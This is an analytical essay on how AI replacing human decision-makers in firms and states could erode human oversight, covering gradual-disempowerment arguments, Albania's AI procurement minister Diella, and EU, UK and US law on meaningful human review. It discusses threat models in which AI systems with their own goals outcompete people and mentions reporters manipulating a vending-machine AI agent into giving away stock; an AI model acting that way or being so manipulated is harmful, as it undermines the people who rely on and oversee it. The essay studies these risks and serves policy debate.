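The bank loses $1.50 on every decision it reviews, so it stops reviewing, even though the bank and the outsiders together would be $2.00 better off if it continued. A bank that kept reviewing for reasons of conscience would be $1.50 a decision worse off than rivals that stopped.

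Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen across the economy. As computing gets cheaper, so does having AI do a task, but checking the result takes human time, so that cost falls much less. Firms then find it "privately rational" to use AI without checking its work, while other people bear much of the risk.

Liability can change the bank's choice. Suppose the bank must pay outsiders an average of *L* dollars for each error. It will keep the review if

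0.005 × (500 + *L*) > 4

which holds when *L* is more than $300. If the bank has to compensate outsiders in full, review saves it $6.00 and it keeps the reviewer out of self-interest. If only one injured applicant in three manages to claim the $700, *L* is about $233 and the bank drops the review again. A right to damages therefore does little if applicants cannot prove that the software was wrong.

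Proving liability for AI is a real problem in the European Union. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have adapted court procedure to address it, but according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 and has no successor planned. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. However, it covers defective products, not bad decisions in general.

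Liability also eases the competitive pressure, because every bank under the same law bears the same costs. But it protects the reviewer's job only while review saves more than it costs. If better software cut the error rate to 0.5%, review would save the bank and the outsiders together only $3.00, and even a fully liable bank would be right to drop it. The same is true if the software doesn't improve but the reviewer catches only a quarter of the errors.

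The bank could also review only some of the files. Suppose it can identify the riskiest fifth, and these contain 80% of the errors. Reviewing only those costs an average of $0.80 per decision and saves the bank $2.00, so it would pay for this even without liability. The clerk would see far fewer files, but the bank would have a good reason to want her to read them.

The bank could instead pay 5 cents a decision for a different AI system to check the software. The check would pay for itself if it caught one error in a hundred. Catalini and colleagues warn that such checks create false confidence, because AI systems can share the same blind spots.

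The bank would leave some harms out of its calculation even if it were fully liable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the examples of losing dignity at work and losing the ability to direct one's own life, which companies barely consider when they assess their risks.

### Owners who stay human

The main economic objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that people own companies. They could refuse to let AI take over the decisions, and if they allow it, they will still receive the profits. If AI systems earn no wages, the income workers used to earn will go to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, firms can copy them so easily that competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. Economic power would then end up with a small number of people,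 which is a serious danger but different from all of humanity losing power.

Machines may even strengthen the owners' control. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) explains that owners give managers discretion so that someone can adapt when the unexpected happens. When owners can compute the right decision, they need managers less and can instruct a machine instead. In Fama and Jensen's account, somebody has to monitor managers, and owners would then have fewer of them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), discussing corporations run by AI, observes that owners will not readily let AI pursue its own aims at their expense. But it adds that the owner of a successful company might rationally pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals.

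*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that an owner could compete by letting AI make as much money as possible with no oversight. This is a good objection to the claim that all people will lose power, because the owner would be rich and would have chosen the goal. But it assumes that firms will stop using human decision-makers, since no person would decide what the company buys, whom it hires or which customers it refuses.

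Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that owning capital is enough to keep power. They cite Millidge's argument about the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud adds the example of a king who owned everything and had absolute power, but whose successors became figureheads. Both examples show that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but the power passed to other people. The English kings also lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which people noticed at the time.

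The economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control, and expects checks and balances to last. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, which quotes him, replies that competition will force owners to put AI in charge and take people out of the loop, because those who don't will lose to those who do. This argument is persuasive for industries with thin profits and many rivals, but less so for a few large companies with comfortable profits, which can afford some inefficiency and might agree on limits.

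Workers, voters and regulators may resist even if owners don't. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that speeds up AI adoption. In their scenario, companies that profit from AI use their wealth to weaken the rules and win over the public, which lets them adopt more AI. Jedlička thinks this leaves out organized opposition and social conflict, and expects people to react before advanced AI arrives.

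Kulveit and colleagues recommend rules that require human oversight, but they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a firm loses by following a rule, the more it gains by evading it, and a country that enforces the rule may fall behind one that doesn't. A rule can still be useful when firms have a reason to evade it. Companies have an incentive to evade taxes, for example, yet most governments still collect them. It is uncertain how hard people will resist, and Jedlička offers historical comparisons only to illustrate how they might.

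### Whether a firm could go back

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* imagines a board that tries to change direction against its AI's advice and sees the share price plummet because the AI had a far better strategy. The directors keep all their legal powers and can still overrule the AI, but doing so has become expensive. It isn't obvious that a board loses anything by following good advice.

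A firm is less able to return to human decision-makers when nobody is left who could do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of skills can begin before AI takes over a task. If people expect AI to do it soon, firms stop training staff for it and students stop learning it, which makes AI more necessary once it arrives. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI agents erodes the skills that supervision requires, so people who remain as supervisors may not be able to take over either.

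*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* answers that slow problems leave time to respond, and that people will understand them better once they begin and will have powerful AI to help. That is reasonable as long as some firms still employ people who know the work. The first bank to dismiss its loan officers can hire replacements from its competitors. If every bank has dismissed them, a bank that wants them back will have to train new ones while its rivals continue lending with software.

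### Whether the economy served people because it needed them

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to illustrate the premise that the economy served people because it depended on them. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, and customers can afford it mainly because they do useful work themselves. Labor has received around 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If wages disappeared, most people would lose much of their influence over what firms produce.

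They distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) supports part of this argument with a formal model. In the model, AI systems competing for human cooperation bid up the share that people receive until the winner gains nothing. But once AI no longer depends on people, human cooperation is worth nothing to any bidder, however many there are. The result depends on the assumption that AI systems have their own goals and resources. If people own the AI and receive what it earns, they don't need to sell it their cooperation.

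One objection to the premise is that economies already support many people whose work they don't need, such as retired people in rich countries, who can live for decades on pensions and savings. This arrangement depends on other people honoring retirees' claims. Most of those people are workers who have aging parents and expect to retire themselves, and the state backs the claims by protecting savings and paying public pensions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistributing AI's profits would likewise shift the burden of support onto the state. If dividends and benefits replaced wages, nearly everyone would depend on the state as pensioners do now, and far fewer people would be working and paying the taxes that fund it.

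## Whether states could stop depending on human decisions

A state that supported most of its citizens might need much less from them. Today a state needs people in at least four roles. Taxpayers fund it, soldiers and police defend it and enforce its laws, officials carry out its decisions, and voters choose who runs it. Only voting exists to give people a say, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the other roles also give people influence, perhaps more than voting does, because a government that mistreats the people it relies on will soon find it hard to govern.

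### Taxpayers, soldiers, officials and voters

The argument builds on the sociologist Charles Tilly's view that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their citizens for money, labor and military service. A ruler who needs a motivated army drawn from the whole population has a reason to extend political rights, and one whose economy needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed two generations later. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse orders.

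An invented example shows how the tax incentive works. Suppose a government spends an extra $10,000 on a child's schooling, which raises her lifetime earnings by $50,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury gets back $15,000, so even a government that cares only about revenue has a reason to fund the schooling. Now suppose AI does most skilled work and the same schooling raises her earnings by only $20,000. The treasury gets back $6,000 and loses $4,000 on every child. Voters might still insist on good schools, but the finance ministry would no longer expect the extra spending to raise revenue.

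Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make states less dependent on people in other ways too. Governments have to avoid antagonizing the families and towns their soldiers come from, but they wouldn't face this constraint with autonomous weapons. Surveillance software could let a government stop a protest before it starts. Human officials use judgment when they apply the law, and software could take over much of that work. Citizens would still have votes, but the politicians they elect might ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means.

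A government might stop depending on human decisions without wanting to be rid of its citizens. If it keeps people in charge of defense, it may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Software can process claims day and night at a lower cost than officials can. An AI system under proper control is also more obedient than an official, since it does not build a power base, take bribes or defy the government out of conviction. But the freedom that lets an official steer a contract to her cousin also lets her refuse an illegal order, so a government that removes this freedom to stop corruption also removes her ability to refuse.

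One objection is that voting rights can protect people whose work the state does not need. Politicians in rich democracies are wary of cutting pensions, for example, because pensioners vote. Governments also care for people with severe disabilities who will never repay the cost in taxes, which is hard to explain by dependence alone.

A vote counts only if other people act on the result. When a president loses an election and refuses to leave, the outcome depends on whether officials, judges and soldiers keep obeying him. Today he needs many thousands of them. If software and autonomous weapons did most of their work, he might need only the few people who control those systems.

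### Oil states and Norway

Some governments already depend fairly little on their people's work. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on income from outside, such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the loyalty of people who could overthrow it, such as army officers and rich families. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will have less reason to invest in people, just as rulers with oil do.

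Norway is an obvious test because it has a lot of oil and is still a democracy. It adopted its constitution in 1814, had given women and men the vote by 1913, and found its first big oil field in 1969. By then it had independent courts, competing parties and a civil service used to accounting for public money. Those institutions controlled the oil revenue, much of which went into a state fund for later generations.

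But Norway still needs its citizens to pay income tax, staff the ministries and serve as conscripts. Its experience is therefore good evidence that a large outside income need not ruin a democracy that already works, and much weaker evidence that a democracy would survive if the state stopped needing its citizens.

The unfree oil states are ambiguous evidence too. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found large quantities of oil there in 1938, so oil cannot have created the absolute monarchy, though oil money may have helped preserve it.

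The comparison with oil may understate the danger, because AI might do the jobs of soldiers and officials. Oil money can only pay people to do those jobs, so even the richest oil state has to keep some of its people loyal. But a government with an oil field usually controls it, whereas private companies in a few countries earn most of the profits from AI. Most governments would have no such income and would still have to tax what their own people earn and buy. A government that did live on taxes from a handful of AI companies would have a strong reason to please them.

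The comparison suggests that income that does not come from citizens removes one of the pressures on a government to serve them, and that institutions that are already strong can make up for the loss. If that is right, a country should strengthen its courts, auditors and legislature before the money arrives, as Norway happened to do.

### Administration and authority

A government can automate a lot of administration without giving up political authority, which is the power to make rules and decide their purpose. Administration only applies those rules. When software checks a birth register and issues a certificate, it saves the citizen time and has little effect on who holds power. Automated administration can still do serious harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, but ministers had adopted the policy and could end it. Political authority passes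 to software when the people who are supposed to make the rules can no longer change them or no longer try to.

Many decisions fall between the two. A public tender, in which companies bid for a government contract, has detailed rules, but someone has to judge whether a low bid is good value or a sign of bad work. Officials can use this judgment to favor a friend and claim they chose the bid for its quality. Corruption in tenders is an old problem in Albania, where the government's main goal is to join the European Union. The government has promised to give the job to an AI minister.

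### A minister called Diella

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the Albanian government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it on OpenAI and Microsoft models, according to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*.

On September 11, 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an AI system, would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), from the law firm Akin Gump's AI policy record, describes its main task as overseeing tenders by assessing each bid independently and objectively. Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, says decisions would move from the ministries to Diella step by step.

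The legal basis for Diella's appointment was much less novel than the announcement, because a person still answers for what the AI minister does. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that Article 3 of President Bajram Begaj's decree appointing Rama as prime minister also made Rama directly responsible for Diella. The decree left open whether a contract would be valid if Diella chose the winner and no official approved it. Particle.news reports that Gazmend Bardhi, an opposition politician, called the appointment potentially unconstitutional and that legal experts wanted Diella's status clarified. Parliament did little to clarify it. When Rama presented Diella there, opposition members banged on their desks and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

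Since its promotion, Diella has done useful work, but mostly the same work as before. *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a Kosovo newspaper's summary of a New York Times article from January 2026, says Diella helps people apply for government services online, so they get documents faster and avoid a system full of corrupt officials. People still expected it to start judging bids soon. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW, the German broadcaster, that no public evidence showed Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

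The same newspaper summary reports that in December 2025 experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with the government's own account. In November 2026 Rama said that Albania was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system, and that Diella was preparing to offer solutions for each stage of the process. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, Delina Ibrahimaj, the economy minister, also treated the use of AI in procurement as a target for the following autumn. If tenders did become fairer in Diella's first months in office, the cause is more likely to be something people did than the AI.

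Rama's own figures show how much can change without an AI minister. Direct negotiations with no competition fell from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012, the year before his party took power, to 2.4% in 2025. He also said that 23% of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These figures come from a prime minister defending his government, and they describe only the form of a tender, which can be rigged even when it has several bidders.

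### The agency that built it

In December 2025, Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organized crime put AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest. The prosecutors allege that senior officials at the agency rigged tenders for a criminal group and took kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

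No court has found any of this to be true. In August 2026 the director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies faced charges, but prosecutors had not indicted them. In October the former director was still under investigation, and the High Court had replaced her house arrest with a ban on leaving the country and a duty to report to the police twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK*.

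The allegations are also narrower than some of the coverage suggests. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money, but IntelliNews notes that the contracts for developing Diella are not among the tenders that prosecutors think the group rigged. Nobody has shown that Diella itself favored a bidder, and it could hardly have if it was not yet judging bids.

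The case still matters for the plan, because AKSHI oversees the system. Software that can't be bribed would offer little protection if the people who maintain it were corrupt. One suspicion, reported in Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*, is that officials wrote the criteria of several large tenders to suit particular companies. If so, the cheating happened before anyone compared the bids, and an incorruptible judge would have picked the same winners.

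### Two statements in one week

24 Orë's *"IA do të jetë ndryshim loje", Rama nga Parisi* (2026) reports that Rama said at the Paris Peace Forum on November 10, 2026, that Albania was aiming for public procurement carried out entirely with AI. On November 17 he presented a new procurement model, in which a central purchasing body will buy for the ministries. AI will analyze the risks, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). In the government's own summary, Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama stressed this time that technology will support every step but people will still make the decisions.

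The two statements may describe the same plan. "Entirely with AI" could mean that AI has a part in every step, and "human" could mean that an official signs at the end. Some of what Rama described on November 17 is administrative work. A company that wants to bid will no longer have to collect certificates from separate offices, because Diella will keep a virtual file on it and draw on more than 40 public registers.

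Other parts go further. Rama said that Diella would oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings, and the review and scoring of bids. If officials do this work and Diella checks it for irregularities, the usual roles of human and machine are reversed. That could be a good arrangement, since it is harder for an official to inflate a price ceiling when she knows that software will compare it with hundreds of others. If Diella does the work and officials approve it, they are in the loop but may have little left to decide, because the software will already have settled what the state is buying, the most it will pay and which bid is best.

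Whether she is a decision-maker then depends on what happens when she prefers the second-ranked bid. In a country that has promised incorruptible tenders, an official who overrides the machine will look bribed. Even if she has noticed that the top-ranked company has never built a bridge, signing is much safer for her career. Rama's government could protect her by requiring written reasons for every override and having a second person review them. According to IntelliNews, it was still not fully clear in August how Diella would oversee tenders.

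### Who chooses the winner

Rama's case for an AI minister is easy to sympathize with. "We are a country of cousins", he said in January 2026, where it is hard to be totally fair, and software has no relatives to favor. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a good bid, just as the bank's board had to choose a risk limit before the software could turn down the baker.

Suppose two companies bid to repair a road, and Diella gives each a score out of 100 for price and for quality. Company A is cheaper and scores 90 for price and 60 for quality. Company B scores 70 and 85. If *w* is the weight on price, A's total is 90*w* + 60(1 − *w*) and B's is 70*w* + 85(1 − *w*).

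| Weight on price | Company A | Company B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0 | 77.5 | B |
| 60% | 78.0 | 76.0 | A |

The winner changes when *w* passes 25/45, or about 56%. Even if Diella scores both bids with perfect fairness, the person who chose the weight will have chosen the winner if they could guess roughly what each company would offer. The person who writes the specification can also choose the winner. If it requires ten years' experience with a particular kind of asphalt and only one local company has that experience, the others can't win under any weighting.

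Diella would therefore remove some discretion and move the rest to other people. The officials who used to score bids could no longer favor relatives. Those who set the weights, write the specifications and instruct the model would gain influence, as would anyone who can change the model or switch it off. Some of these people work at AKSHI, which reports directly to Rama, according to Anliker, a journalist at the Neue Zürcher Zeitung. Tirana Times reports that local media also link the project to the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, which has presented "Diella 2.0" as part of its own work.

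Moving discretion in this way can be an improvement. Officials can publish the weights before the bids arrive and apply the same ones to every road contract, so that anyone who wants to help one company has to do it publicly. An auditor can submit the same bid many times under different company names and see whether the scores change. This test doesn't work on a human official who remembers the first bid. The government says Diella's decisions will be open to audit. An audit is most useful if the auditors don't answer to the people who run the system.

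A central system may also let a criminal group control many contracts by corrupting only a few officials, whereas it would have to corrupt many if each ministry judged its own tenders. A hidden change to the system could tilt every tender at once. Part of this risk comes from centralizing purchasing and would exist without AI. Bidders might also learn to manipulate the software, much as reporters persuaded an AI agent running a vending machine to give away its stock.

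The Albanian plan leaves lawmaking to people, but the United Arab Emirates has chosen to use AI there as well. In April 2025 the Emirati cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI to help write laws, track their effects and suggest amendments. As in Albania, the AI is meant only to recommend, and the Emirati rulers and ministers still decide what becomes law. But recommending a law affects far more than recommending a road builder, and a minister who receives a stream of proposed amendments may have as little time for each as the bank's clerk has for her files. Albanians who dislike the results can vote against Rama, whom the decree makes responsible for Diella, while Emiratis do not elect their rulers.

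## How the law separates real human involvement from a formality

Rama's promise that people will still make the decisions in Albanian tenders means little if officials just sign off on whichever bid Diella scored highest. Legislators and judges elsewhere have faced the same problem in decisions about loans, dismissals and welfare payments. If a rule depends on whether a person took part in a decision, a court must be able to determine whether that person did more than sign it.

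Suppose the clerk at the baker's bank handles 1,000 loan applications a month and accepts the software's recommendation on 990 of them. The legal rules differ a good deal in how they treat what looks like rubber-stamping.

### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

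The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats this as a ban, so a company can break it even if no applicant objects. A company may fully automate a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

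Read literally, the word "solely" would let a bank escape the article by having a clerk press a key. A baker refused by the bank's software would lose the right to insist on a human if a clerk had spent four seconds confirming the refusal. The right to an explanation of how the system works depends on the same word. Wilson and colleagues think the vast majority of AI systems in use probably fall outside the article, and that people may learn very little about these systems.

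Europe's data-protection authorities tried to close the gap in guidelines they finalized in 2018. Under the guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. On this reading, the clerk's 99% rate of agreement with the software is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't settle the matter. If she reads the baker's accounts and can approve the loan, the decision isn't solely automated, however often she agrees with the software. The guidelines do not bind judges, though, and two courts later tested human involvement in quite different ways.

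### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said the lenders made the actual decisions. The data-protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges there asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

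In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court checked three conditions: there has to be a decision, it has to rest solely on automated processing, and it has to affect the person significantly. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. The third condition was met because the score played a "determining role" in lending: the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

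The judges also worried about evasion. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to applicants, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the score was calculated. After the judgment, SCHUFA's scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions covers it. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid exception, partly because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

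Nobody in this case examined what the bank's employee did. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' refusals. Another score might not count as a decision if the refusal figures were different. The court gave no percentage for "almost all".

This matters for the clerk because the finding concerns low scores, while her 99% agreement rate covers every application. Her rate for low scores alone could be very different. Suppose that at each of two banks the clerk accepts every recommendation to lend, and all ten of her overrides are loans that the software recommended refusing.

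| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refusals the software recommends | 200 | 20 |
| Refusals the clerk turns into loans | 10 | 10 |
| Recommendations accepted | 99% | 99% |
| Recommended refusals that stand | 95% | 50% |

Bank A resembles the banks in the SCHUFA case. At Bank B, only about half of the software's recommended refusals become final, so it would be odd to say the software had already decided. A supervisor who knew only the overall acceptance rate could not tell the banks apart.

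The judgment applies less clearly when a bank calculates its own scores. The broad reading of "decision" would still fit, but the worry about evasion is weaker because the bank has the information that the applicant needs. The lender's diligence also makes no difference under the judgment. If SCHUFA's scores were excellent, a careful lender who read every file would still follow them nearly every time, and the scores would still count as decisions. This helps the applicant, because a company can't escape Article 22 just by putting someone at the end of the process; it would have to give the score less weight.

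### What the reviewers at Uber did

In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of the human reviewers themselves. Uber had shut several drivers out of its app because it suspected them of fraud. It argued that its software only flagged possible fraud, which a specialist team in Kraków then investigated. At least two employees had to agree before Uber removed a driver permanently. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021. As described, the procedure sounds serious, with more human involvement than most loan applicants get.

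The appeal judges found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, or that they had any real influence on the outcome. A parallel case about Ola, another ride-hailing company, was easier because no person had taken part. Ola had docked drivers' pay for rides that its system classified as invalid, and the court treated this as an automated decision too.

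The Uber ruling puts the burden of proof on the company, which is sensible because the drivers could not know what happened in Kraków. It also means a second signature adds nothing unless the company can show that at least one of the two people thought about the case. The clerk's bank would need evidence of what she reads, what training she has, and what happens when she disagrees. Her ten overrides would help, since they prove she can reject a recommendation. A clerk who had accepted all 1,000 recommendations might have worked just as carefully, but her bank would find it harder to prove.

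A company can also manufacture such evidence. If the bank adds a box marked "I have considered all relevant information", the clerk will tick it 1,000 times a month. Judges would do better to pick a few refusals and ask her to explain them.

### Article 14, duty by duty

The EU's 2024 AI Act attaches its main duties to "high-risk" systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or manage workers. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes draft guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that a person's involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose and area of use. There is an exception for systems that only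 prepare a decision or do not materially influence it, but it does not cover systems that profile people, as credit scoring does. Adding a clerk may therefore take a bank's credit decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the scoring system remains high-risk under the AI Act.

The provider, the company that develops the system, must do most of the work. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The safeguards must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organization that uses it) to put in place, or do both. The article then lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as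 appropriate and proportionate". The table applies each item to the clerk, with one invented example of real compliance and one of a formality.

| The overseer must be able to | Real compliance at the bank | A formality |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | The clerk knows that the software judges seasonal businesses badly, and sees when it starts refusing every bakery | A 200-page manual |
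| Remain aware of automation bias | She practices on files with planted errors and learns which ones she missed | A warning at the bottom of the screen |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that 7% is an estimated chance of default and that the board chose the 5% limit | A red or green light |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She approves the loan and the money goes out | A button that returns the file to her manager |
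| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt refusals while someone looks into a fault | A stop button that she needs permission to press |

Deployers of remote biometric identification, such as systems that recognize faces in a crowd, also may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception can therefore cover police and border guards, who are among those with the most reason to use such systems.

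Article 14 requires the provider to make human oversight possible, but it does not require a person to approve each decision. A supervisor "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene, may be enough. The article also sets no minimum number of overrides, so a 99% acceptance rate does not by itself breach it. On this point the article is right, because a quota would push the clerk to overrule good recommendations.

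The duty about automation bias is the most unusual of the five. Statutes rarely name a particular error of human judgment, and this one only requires the provider to enable people to remain aware of it. A clerk who knows about automation bias may still have only thirty seconds for each file, and the company that writes the software doesn't set the clerk's quota. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce.

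Under the European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), the bank has its own duty to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is the part of the Act closest to the idea of meaningful involvement, and it is the most useful test in the clerk's case. If her manager reversed all ten of her overrides, the bank's records would still show the 99% figure, but she would have no authority and the bank would be in breach. The article does not list time as a requirement. A regulator could treat it as part of "support", but a bank could argue that providing a help desk was enough.

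### Later dates and unfinished standards

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses, including credit scoring and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The legislators said that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were late, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs too much.

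If a system is on the market before the new date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so the seller can keep supplying new copies. A bank that installs scoring software in November 2027 and doesn't change its design might never have to give its clerk a working override under this law. But public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2, 2030, whatever the age of the system.

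The same amendment softened a general duty to train staff. Organizations that use AI must now "take measures to support" their employees' understanding of it, but they don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. Article 26 still sets a stricter requirement for overseers to be competent, which covers only high-risk systems and applies only from the later dates.

Companies that want to prepare have little official guidance on human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on what Articles 14 and 26 require in practice. Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, has already issued its own *Human oversight guideline*, but companies cannot assume that other countries will read the law as Spain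 does.

Much of the detail will come from a technical standard, because a provider that follows an officially recognized one is presumed to comply with the law. Judging by its contents page, the draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by the German standards body DIN, is more demanding in places than the Act. It has clauses on testing for automation bias, where the Act mentions only awareness, and on overseers who have too much to do. It also provides for cases in which nobody could technically intervene in real time, and lists retrospective review as a category of oversight. Later review may be enough for a loan that the bank can still grant next week, but it would be of little use to a driver who has already lost a month's income.

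The draft was open for public comment in Germany until October 7, 2026, according to DIN. The committees that write such standards are therefore deciding what "override" and "stop" will mean, though few people know who sits on them. The EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions. On November 27 she asked the Commission for more transparency about how standards bodies develop the AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

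### Britain, Colorado and California

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful, and anyone assessing it must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. So even if the law is read literally, the bank can no longer rely on the clerk's keystroke, and her 99% would matter because her decisions rest almost entirely on a profile.

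But Britain also made full automation easier. A company may now automate most significant decisions if it informs people, lets them respond, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. The stricter ban now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. So if a regulator finds that the clerk's involvement is meaningless, the bank can carry on as long as a refused applicant can ask for a human review. The law does not obviously prevent the bank from giving that review to the same clerk.

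American rules come mostly from the states. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law that would have let people appeal an adverse decision to a human where technically feasible. Legislators postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law also provides for human review after an adverse decision, but only as far as this is commercially reasonable. That condition encourages the bank to repeat its calculation about the $4 review, which left out the losses of refused applicants. The clerk's acceptance rate hardly matters under this approach, since the right concerns the second look at a case, not the first.

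The 2025 version of California's No Robo Bosses Act would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. If they relied primarily on one, a human reviewer would have had to gather and consider other evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying it was too broad.

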